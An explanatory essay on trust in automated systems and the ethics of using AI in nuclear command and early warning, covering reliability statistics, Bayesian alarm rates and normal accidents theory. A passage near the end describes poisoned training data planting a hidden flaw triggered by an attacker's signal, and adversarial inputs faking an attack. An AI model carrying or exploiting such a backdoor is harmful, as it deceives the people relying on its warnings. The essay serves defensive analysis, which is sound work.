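# Trust in automated systems and the ethics of delegating catastrophic decisions, above all nuclear ones

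## What does it mean to delegate a catastrophic decision to a machine?

Delegating a decision to a machine means giving it some or all of the work of deciding, from selecting the evidence to carrying out the act. Most such delegation is harmless, as when a thermostat runs a boiler or an autopilot holds an airliner on course. It becomes contentious when one irreversible error could kill millions of people, and nuclear weapons are the extreme case. A missile can fly between continents in about half an hour, and governments that fear a surprise attack have used computers since the 1950s to help them detect one in time. How far they should rely on those computers is both an engineering question and a moral one. Reliance here means acting on what a machine reports or does, whether or not one trusts it. A president who orders a launch because of a radar warning relies on the radar even while doubting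 it.

Other grave decisions raise the same problem. The crew of an air-defence battery may have seconds to judge whether a radar track is a missile or an airliner. In a nuclear power station, protection circuits shut down the reactor when readings pass a set limit, because waiting for an operator could take too long. The reactor is the easier case because a mistaken shutdown only interrupts some electricity generation, whereas shooting down an airliner by mistake kills everyone on board.

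### Four stages of automation

Ordinary talk treats automation as a switch: either a person decides or the machine does. Engineers long ago replaced the switch with a ladder of up to ten levels, from a person who does everything to a person with no part in the process, but the ladder measured mainly who held the final say. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a finer division. They distinguished four kinds of work that a machine can take over:

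1. gathering information, as when a satellite scans for the heat of rocket engines;
2. analysing it, as when software classes a bright spot as a missile or as sunlight on cloud;
3. choosing an action, as when a program ranks the possible responses;
4. carrying the action out, as when a circuit fires the motor.

Each kind of work can be fully manual, fully automatic or anything in between, and a single system can automate each kind to a different degree.

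The division matters because a person can make the final decision after machines have determined nearly everything before it. Suppose that software filters the satellite data, estimates the probability of an attack and offers a president three responses out of the thirty that planners drew up. The president freely picks one, and an officer turns a key. If the software misclassified sunlight as a rocket plume at the second stage, the president is choosing among three responses to an attack that is not happening, and the screen that might reveal the mistake relies on the same faulty classification. On the old ladder this would still look like firm human control, because no weapon moves without a human order.

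Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. An officer who used to read a radar screen and now supervises a program that reads it has a different job with new demands. They therefore judged how much to automate first by the effect on human performance, and second by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. With nuclear weapons, the consequences of an error are so severe that they can decide the matter alone, even as a secondary test.

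### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe human control in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot act until that person approves. A person on the loop supervises a machine that acts by itself, and can step in to stop it. When everyone is out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time. The usual, though imperfect, nuclear example is the Soviet Perimeter system, which could pass on a launch order if the leadership had died. All three labels describe the moment of approval and omit the earlier stages. A decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person formally decides, keeps somebody in the loop by definition, however little that person can check.

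People who make decisions with a machine's advice can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that such deference can turn a person who makes the final decision into one who merely observes decisions that AI has generated. That person is still formally in the loop. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it should be followed, as when a commander dismisses a correct warning because the last three were false.

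### Deterrence and the clock

A state might let a decision of this size depend on a few minutes of sensor data because of deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening a response that would make the attack not worthwhile. The threat fails if the attacker can first destroy the means of response. Nuclear states therefore want a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Submarines at sea are the most secure form because they are hard to find. Missiles in silos are at known positions, so an attacker can target them.

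Launch on warning is one way around that weakness. A state that launches after it detects an attack, but before the warheads land, saves its silo missiles from destruction, but it must rely on sensors alone. A state that waits for the warheads to land does not need a computer to confirm that the attack was real. In *On the Precipice*, a study of American nuclear command, Hays (2026) sets out three possible postures for the United States: retaliate on unambiguous confirmation of a large attack, wait for the first detonations, or ride out the whole strike and then respond. American plans contain elements of all three, and Washington deliberately does not disclose which it would follow. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that leaders might have only minutes to decide under launch on warning, but days or weeks in a slower crisis.

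Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has to cope with either case. It consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures used to warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. Its designers work to what Hays calls the "always/never rule": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. These requirements conflict, because most changes that make a launch quicker and surer also remove an obstacle to a mistaken one.

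### From satellite to silo

The outline of the American procedure is public. Hays puts the warning time at fifteen to thirty minutes for an intercontinental attack, but only minutes for some missiles fired from submarines or from within a region. No official timetable divides that time into steps, so the minutes given here for assessment and launch are rough figures that Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, used in public.

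Detection takes about one minute. Infrared satellites will probably register an attack first, from the heat of the rockets. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain pick up the missiles later in their flight. American practice requires both, on the reasoning that two independent kinds of sensor are unlikely to be wrong together. Machines have done most of this work for decades. In the 1950s the SAGE air-defence network used computers to process radar data and track bombers. The first missile-warning radars filtered clutter from their own returns, and by the 1970s warning satellites automatically recognised a missile's infrared signature.

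Assessment takes about three minutes. Software combines the sensor data and must distinguish launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and false signals planted by an intruder. Officers then judge the result. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the present systems as semi-automated, since they detect and track while people interpret. The officers confer in a threat conference, the first in a series of calls that bring in more senior people as the evidence gets stronger.

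If the warning isn't ruled out as a false alarm, a missile attack conference connects the president with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs US nuclear forces. The call follows a script. The others advise, but only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

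A military aide who accompanies the president carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans, codes and communications equipment. With only a few minutes to decide, the president chooses from a library of prepared strikes, or from options that planners have adapted to the crisis, and proves his or her identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit". The president already relies on other people to write the options, and software that ranked or shortened the list would extend that delegation to a machine.

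Sending the order and carrying it out takes about five minutes for missiles in silos and fifteen for those in submarines. The command centre turns the decision into a short encrypted message and transmits it over several radio and satellite channels at once. Aircraft trailing long antennas relay it to submerged submarines at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together to launch. Most of the weapons also have electronic locks that open only with the right code. Hays observes that designers meant these locks to slow the process, which makes them a poor fit with software built for speed. A bomber can turn back, but nobody can disable a land-based missile after launch.

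These figures add up to about fifteen minutes for missiles in silos, which is all the warning time at the lower end of Hays's range. Any delay in reaching the president or confirming the data leaves less time to think. The role of machines varies across the four stages. They gather most of the information and do much of the analysis, people choose, and in the last stage machines transmit the message and people turn the keys. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, Pranay Vaddi, who oversaw arms control at the National Security Council, said that no American nuclear delivery system now has autonomy in choosing or striking its targets.

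### Where AI has entered, and where it has not

Much of this automation is older than what people now call AI, and accounts of its current use differ partly because they define AI differently. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes NC3 as a collection of more than 200 components and reports that simpler forms of AI already operate in some of them, including early-warning sensors. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Both can be right if the memo counts as AI the kind of automatic pattern recognition that satellites have performed since the 1970s, and Shanahan means modern machine learning. Neither identifies a particular fielded system, so the public record supports at most the claim that some sensors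 use automated recognition and that no machine-learning system is known to advise a president on whether to launch.

Shanahan's remark about intentions is harder to reconcile with what commanders have said. In testimony quoted by Hays, Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of opportunities to bring machine learning into the nuclear systems architecture. This is a declared plan to use AI, but in support of decisions that remain under human authority. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Cotton's successor, Adm. Richard Correll, told the command's 2026 symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems. Correll listed the two as parts of one modernisation effort but did not announce that AI would be used inside NC3.

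The Pentagon does not seem to be treating nuclear uses of AI as urgent. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that these uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They did report continuing progress on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3, which helps protect the network but plays no part in choosing what action to take.

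The most concrete projects concern warning. In 2024, according to Agahi, the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, followed in 2026 with a more ambitious plan. Its solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, gave companies until 24 September to respond. The office wants software that combines video, satellite images, radar and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats, and that displays new data within five seconds, ideally two. The software must attach a confidence score to each alert and feed automated command systems directly. The solicitation leaves the human role open, since the alerts should suit an analyst in the loop, a person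 on the loop or an automated process. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the request as a missile-defence project, and nothing has been fielded yet. But missile-defence and nuclear-warning systems track many of the same objects, so a picture made for one could inform the other.

Officials who favour such projects draw the line between the second stage and the third. Chris McGuire, the other former official in the ChinaTalk interview, called it "profoundly wrong" to read the American pledge of human control as a ban on AI in NC3. He thinks AI belongs throughout the system, above all in early warning and detection, as long as the president decides whether to use the weapons. That position is coherent, but if the AI made an error in early warning or detection, the president would receive it as fact.

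AI can also affect nuclear decisions without anyone installing it in NC3. Shanahan thought AI was "all but certain" to enter neighbouring systems. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary intelligence networks, sensors and weapons feed into them or could. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran. An analyst might use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers questions and carries out tasks in language, to summarise reports on a foreign army. The summary might go into an assessment, and the assessment into a briefing on nuclear options, where nobody may know that a machine wrote part of it. At a minimum, Shanahan would require anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear planning to declare it.

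## When does an automated system deserve trust?

A declaration that AI wrote part of an assessment helps only readers who know how far to trust the AI. Most philosophers treat trust as a moral relation between people, while engineers treat it as an attitude towards a machine and ask whether that attitude fits what the machine can do.

### Trust and mere reliance

Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), complained that moral philosophers had almost ignored trust, and set out to distinguish it from reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his routine and not on his good will. For Baier, trusting people means leaving them able to harm something one values, confident that they will not. Only someone who trusts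 in this way can be betrayed. Reliance can also outlast trust. Customers who learn that somebody has poisoned food in the local shop may keep buying there because they have no choice.

Ryan (2020) drew on this tradition in *In AI We Trust* to argue that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. The paper was a response to a European Commission expert group that had called for "trustworthy AI", meaning the technology itself as well as its makers. Ryan grants that people can have confidence in a system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its failures, but argues that trust also requires that the other party could betray them and that it acts from good will or a sense of what it owes them. Software feels nothing for its users and cannot bear responsibility, so it can disappoint them but not betray them. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only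 because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict and rely on good treatment without trusting him. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about software in the clinic. Ryan worries that talk of trustworthy machines diverts responsibility from the companies that build and use them.

One reply is that trust in a machine is trust in the people behind it, so that someone who trusts a bridge trusts its builders and inspectors. Ryan can accept that, but Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, thinks it leaves something out. A driver who turns the key relies on the car itself, not Honda's employees, to make the ignition fire. On Nickel's account, people trust a device when they are willing to rely on it and also feel entitled to its performance, because performing is what the device is for. The evidence is how they react when it fails. An author whose word processor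 loses a day's work has some reason to be angry with the program, whereas a gambler has no reason to be angry with a coin for landing tails. If the author had merely predicted that the program would work, its failure should cause only puzzlement. Nickel still gives the makers a role in *Trust in engineering*, where engineers "stand behind" the things that other people rely on directly.

Nickel seems right that people can feel entitled to a machine's performance, but Ryan can accept this, since the feeling doesn't give the machine motives. On both views, officers need to know much the same things about a missile-warning system: how well it works, what it is for, and whether the people who built and maintain it have done their jobs.

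### When trust fits the machine

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator may trust an automatic system but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Problems arise when people trust a system more or less than it deserves. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

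Lee and See describe three grounds for trusting an automated system. Performance is what the system does, as its record shows. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people now use it as intended. Trust that rests on only one of these is fragile. If a crew trusts its radar only because it has been right all year, the first mistake leaves them with no other reason to trust it. If they also knew how the radar confuses birds with aircraft, they could judge whether the mistake will recur.

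Nuclear warning systems give weak grounds for trust in their performance, process and purpose. No warning system has ever faced a real nuclear missile attack, so nobody has seen how one performs at its most important task. Trust must therefore depend on process and purpose, but process is hard to examine in software that learned its rules from data. If the Pentagon fed a picture made for missile defence into nuclear warning, it would also weaken trust based on purpose, because the designers had a different use in mind.

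Whatever its grounds, trust can fit a system well or badly, and Lee and See describe the fit with three terms:

- **Calibration** is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.
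- **Specificity** is how closely trust follows a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or a particular time and situation (temporal specificity).

A person can do well on the first and badly on the others. Suppose a satellite system reports missile launches of every kind, including tests and space rockets, so that its crew can check each alert afterwards. In one year, 320 of its 400 alerts prove correct. The crew knows only those totals and treats every alert as 80 per cent likely to be true, but the system works much better at night than when low sunlight catches high cloud.

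| Conditions | Alerts | Correct | Actual reliability | Crew's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 300 | 270 | 90% | 80% (too little) |
| Low sun on cloud | 100 | 50 | 50% | 80% (too much) |
| Whole year | 400 | 320 | 80% | 80% (matches) |

Over the year the crew's trust looks perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong for every alert. At night it is too low, so the crew may waste minutes rechecking a sound report. In low sun the crew gives 80 per cent credence to alerts that are as likely to be false as true. Its trust lacks temporal specificity because it doesn't change with the conditions. If the crew learned that sunlight mattered but only lowered its trust from 82 per cent at night to 74 per cent in low sun, the remaining fault would be poor resolution. Its trust would lack functional specificity if it trusted the system's estimates of where a missile will land just as much as its alerts,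 since those estimates depend on different calculations.

### Should higher stakes raise the standard of evidence?

An alert that is 80 per cent likely to be true is strong enough to justify waking a senior officer but far too weak to justify launching a missile. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow, and whether they had consciously considered the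 question in those terms.

Inductive risk is the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that this risk arises well before the final decision to accept or reject. Any test can produce a false positive, which is finding an effect that is not there, or a false negative, which is missing one that is. With a given test, reducing one kind of error increases the other, and only a better test can reduce both.

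Her main case is a 1978 study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote. Classing every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer and may expose the public to harm, while classing them all as cancer may impose needless costs on industry. Regulators who set the limits for dioxin see the totals but not the judgements behind them.

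Designing warning software involves choices like the pathologists'. An engineer has to decide how bright a spot must be, and for how long, before the program reports a rocket. Lowering the threshold reduces missed launches but causes more false alarms. A president who asks how strong the evidence is may never learn that an engineer already made this tradeoff.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, raised the main objection to Rudner, which is that scientists should assign probabilities and leave it to others to act on them. The same test results might justify giving a batch of polio vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children, although the probability that the batch contains live virus is the same in both cases. Jeffrey illustrates the arithmetic with a skater who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If skating is as good as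 a soaking is bad, the expected benefit is four times the expected harm, and the skater should go. If falling in would instead be a hundred times as bad as skating is good, the expected harm is 25 times the expected benefit, and the skater should stay ashore, even though the ice is no more likely to break.

Rudner had anticipated the objection. He replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct, which still requires a value judgement. His reply is not very convincing, because people can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a second claim about it. Douglas gives a better answer, which is that somebody must classify each slide before anyone can calculate a probability, and the consequences of error bear on that choice too. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, likewise hold that scientific enquiry involves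 some trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

Jeffrey's view favours designing software to report a probability, as the Defense Innovation Unit's confidence scores would, because one alert may inform several decisions with very different stakes. Douglas's view implies that users also need to know which thresholds produced the score and what data the program discarded as noise.

### Do stakes change what a person knows?

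Some philosophers go further than Rudner and hold that stakes help determine what a person knows, a position called pragmatic encroachment. *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology* (Kim 2017) surveys this view. In a standard example, two men at a Boston station, Jeremy and Matt, hear the same passenger say that a train stops at Foxboro. Jeremy hardly cares whether it does, but Matt urgently needs to get there. Jeremy seems to know that the train stops there and may act accordingly, whereas Matt ought to check. If knowing something always permits a person to act on it, then Matt doesn't know, even though his evidence is as good as Jeremy's.

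Critics deny that knowing something always permits a person to act on it. A surgeon may know from the chart that the left kidney has to come out and still be right to check again before operating. Timothy Williamson suggests that Matt does know, but does not know that he knows, and that people judge this lack of second-order knowledge more harshly when the stakes are high. Baron Reed and Keith DeRose object that if knowledge always permitted action, a person in two practical situations at once could both know something and not know it. A duty officer who logs a launch for routine records while advising on retaliation would be in that position.

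These objections favour the simpler account, on which stakes change how much evidence a person needs before acting, but not how strong that evidence is. Everyone in the dispute still agrees that Matt should check. A satellite does not become less accurate because a nuclear launch depends on it, so calibrated trust in the satellite should not change. The standard for relying on it should rise, however, so an officer can believe that an alert is probably true and still be right not to act on it.

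### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

Suppose that software correctly labels 95 of 100 radar tracks as hostile or harmless, that an officer correctly labels 85, and that they have two errors in common. They disagree about 16 tracks, and the software is right about 13 of them. If the officer overrules the software every time they disagree, accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 85. An officer with no other evidence should therefore believe the software.

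That conclusion has limits. The officer may have information that the software lacks, such as a neighbouring country's announcement of a rocket test. The new track may also be unlike the hundred used to score the software, which is a serious worry when the event has never happened before. And even if the officer should generally believe the software when they disagree, it is wrong in 3 of the 16 disagreements, or nearly one in five, which is far too often to justify firing on its output alone.

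The officer can do this arithmetic without understanding how the software works, which raises the question of what inspecting it would add. Plato raised a similar puzzle in the *Meno*. A traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there as surely as one who can justify the belief. Nickel thinks that people should have good reasons for trusting technology and not just be lucky in trusting it, but he takes the puzzle as a serious objection and gives two answers.

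Nickel's first answer, which is also Plato's, is that beliefs without good reasons are unstable. If a crew cannot find out why the software raised a single false alarm, it cannot tell whether the fault affects one satellite on one evening or every alert, so it may abandon a sound system or keep a broken one. His second answer is that people affected by an important decision should be able to give informed consent to it. He recognises that they often have no real choice, such as someone whose long-time home is near a new nuclear power plant. People who live under nuclear deterrence have even less choice, since they cannot move out of range.

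Hidden reasoning also makes a machine's answer hard to combine with other evidence. Suppose a program estimates a 90 per cent probability of an attack, and a radar operator then reports a track. The track strengthens the case only if the program had not already used the radar data. If it had, the president would be counting the same evidence twice. Software that merges satellite and radar data without showing what it used could therefore defeat the American two-sensor rule without anyone noticing.

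Users can have good reasons to trust an algorithm without following it line by line. Nickel suggests that ordinary people can grasp two kinds of evidence, namely that the makers face an effective penalty if the product fails, and that independent parties who share the users' values have staked their reputations on it. The first works poorly for nuclear systems, because a penalty imposed after a mistaken launch would come too late to protect anybody. Independent scrutiny is more promising, although secrecy limits who can carry it out. Nickel concedes that acquiring reasons takes time and attention. A president with six minutes to decide has little of either, so the grounds for relying on a warning system have to come from people who examined it before the alert.

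## Can reliability be shown for events that almost never happen?

In about 65 years of missile warning, no state has launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm. People who examine a warning system before an alert will naturally look at this record, but it is only weak evidence that the system is reliable, and some short algebra shows how weak.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a system fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p large enough to make this chance less than 5 per cent. The largest value not ruled out therefore satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the largest value not ruled out is about 3/n.

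By the rule of three, n independent trials without a failure give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, described the approximation as very accurate when n is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients has shown only that the death rate is probably below 3 per cent.

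If each year of missile warning counts as one trial, 65 years without a mistaken launch put the chance of one below about 1 in 22 a year. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a mistaken launch. Even the 1 in 22 bound is optimistic, because the years are neither independent nor alike. One hidden fault can persist for a decade, and the early record comes from radars and computers that the military has since replaced.

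Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by another route. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for a further time t without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a one in a thousand chance of lasting another million. Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

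An observer who already had good reason to trust the program could be more confident, but most of that confidence would come from the earlier reason rather than from the test. A common reason is that the makers' methods have worked before. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n projects, an observer with no other evidence should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five give only 86 per cent.

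### Can more testing close the gap?

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough when failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) calculates the time needed to test flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running together, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is a poor basis for an estimate of the failure rate.

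Finding and fixing faults makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time rose nearly twelvefold while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones take longer to appear. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the failure-free hours before it are weaker evidence about the repaired program.

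Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. Showing the required reliability takes over a million years if a program handles ten inputs a second, but only 16 days if it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. Missile-warning software might seem to qualify, at least for its chance of missing an attack, because real attacks are so rare. Engineers could run 30,000 simulated attacks within days. If the software detected them all, the rule of three would put its chance of missing an attack below 1 in 10,000.

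That inference holds only if the simulated attacks are a fair sample of real ones, and nobody has a real attack to compare them with. Engineers have test flights, space launches and computer models of what an enemy might do. If they have overlooked some way for an attack to unfold, it is probably missing from both the software and the simulation. Littlewood and Strigini make the general point that a program's reliability in one environment does not carry over to another, and that nobody knew how to measure the difference between the two. Mathematical proof has the same difficulty, because it can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification describes the attack that comes.

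Simulation is still worth doing because it can expose a system's faults and test the people who use it. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. But no exercise can give operators good reason to believe that their own cities are minutes from destruction.

### Learned models and deliberate deceivers

Machine learning makes the gap between testing and use harder to judge. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* (2023) uses the term "brittleness" for an AI system's inability to adapt to situations not covered in its training. A model trained on missiles that follow a simple arc might misread one that manoeuvres. Older software could fail in the same way, but engineers could read its rules and look for the point where they stop working. Retraining a learned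 model on new data may change its behaviour anywhere, so the old version's record does not automatically apply to the new one.

An enemy who wants the system to fail is a worse problem, because the rule of three assumes that test cases and real cases come from the same source, and an enemy can choose the real cases. A program that fails on one input in ten million will pass almost any random test, but an attacker who finds that input can use it to make the program fail every time. The Federation of American Scientists memo lists two methods of attack: "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to mislead a model, and poisoned training data, which can plant a hidden flaw. If the flaw responds only to a signal known to the attacker, it could go unnoticed in every test. It is valuable for testers to attack the system themselves, but if they can't fool it, that shows only that they did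 not find a way.

Deception can make a warning system report a false attack or miss a real one. Rethink Priorities describes how a third party might fake an incoming attack to start a war between two other states. It adds that leaders who fear hacking may be less reassured when the system shows no attack, because they suspect that someone has stopped it from detecting one.

### How often would an alarm be right?

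Even a system whose error rates everyone knew could mislead the people who rely on it. Officers who receive an alarm want to know how likely an attack is, given the alarm. The system's accuracy does not settle this, because the answer also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, a figure known as the prior. Bayes' rule combines the two:

chance of attack given an alarm = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

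The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, and that in calm times the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. Over a million such days, we would expect one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would signal a real attack.

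In a crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to 1 in 1,000 a day. A million such days would contain 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990. It would still give about 100 false alarms. About 91 per cent of alarms would now be real, although the sensors would be no more accurate than before. Whether 91 per cent would be enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

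The crisis figure is unreliable because it depends on the prior probability of an attack, which nobody can measure. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* notes that such probabilities may rest on too little evidence to be more than "fuzzy". If officers assume 1 in 1,000 when the real chance is 1 in 10,000, they will be 91 per cent sure that an alarm is real when they should be only about 50 per cent sure.

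The false-alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, partly because both sides move more forces, which gives sensors and analysts more to misread. Changes in procedure could matter more. Suppose satellites and radars each give a false alarm on 1 day in 100, their errors are independent, and the rate of 1 day in 10,000 comes from requiring both to agree. If commanders in a hurry accept either one alone, false alarms will occur on about 2 days in 100, and an alarm will be right only about 5 per cent of the time, even in a crisis.

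| Illustrative case | Chance of attack per day | True alarms per million days | False alarms per million days | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, both sensors must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Crisis, both sensors must agree | 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 100 | 91% |
| Crisis, one sensor is enough | 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 19,900 | 5% |

American procedure seems to have required less evidence of an attack in a crisis than in calm periods. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how a false alarm could lead to war between the United States and Russia. In the model, each country requires both satellite and radar evidence in calm periods but only one kind in a crisis. The model draws on accounts from the 1980s and 1990s and assumes that procedures have not changed since. The paper's *Appendix and Supplement*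 (2013) cites Bruce Blair's research on NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. According to Blair, NORAD would even have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

Blair also found that NORAD in effect gave strategic intelligence the same weight as satellites or radar, and that any two of the three justified high confidence in an attack. A tense political situation and one faulty sensor could therefore have met that standard. An officer who had already raised their estimate of the probability of an attack because of the tension would be counting the tension twice.

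Records from 1977 to 1983 suggest how much the second sensor filtered out. In those years the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year. These are the lowest level of call, and a report from one sensor system can trigger them. The next level, the threat assessment conference, normally needs a second sensor, and there were never more than two of those in a year. Officers resolved most of the lower-level reports within minutes, but they might not have that long if a nearby submarine fired a missile.

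### Backups that fail together

The calculation for two sensors assumes that their errors are independent. The same assumption makes redundant software look very safe. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each output, so that the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion.

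Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. Two AI models trained on the same missile tests could fail on the same inputs for the same reason.

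Testing will not reliably expose this dependence either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million, the system would be a thousand times less reliable, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Still, in *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability, though researchers disagree about how much. Satellites and radars should do better than two similar programs because they detect different physical signals, but a fault in any software that merges their data can corrupt both.

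### Normal accidents and high reliability

Equipment is only part of a warning system, and sociologists have argued for decades about whether a well-run organisation can make dangerous technology safe. Charles Perrow developed normal accidents theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. As Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, explains it, some accidents are "normal" because they are an inescapable product of how a system is built, even if they are rare. They occur in systems with two properties:

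- **Interactive complexity** means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily understand.
- **Tight coupling** means that steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its engineers can understand a failure even if they cannot contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher. Perrow's chart puts nuclear weapons and military early warning among systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four small failures interacted, and the operators could have handled any one of them if it had occurred by itself. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

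Such systems also make it hard to choose between central and local control. Tight coupling favours central control, because someone with a view of the whole system must act fast, but complexity favours local control, because the people closest to the equipment are the most likely to understand an odd reading. Perrow doubts that an organisation can fully have both. In nuclear command, only the president can order a launch, while the people who know a sensor's quirks may be several phone calls away.

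Supporters of high reliability theory are more hopeful, holding that organisations can run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents if their leaders put safety first. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices they recommend, including backups, constant training, authority for the people nearest the danger, and learning from near misses. Perrow himself supplies some evidence for this view. He concedes that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* were not normal accidents in his sense, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. He also acknowledges that civil aviation has become much safer.

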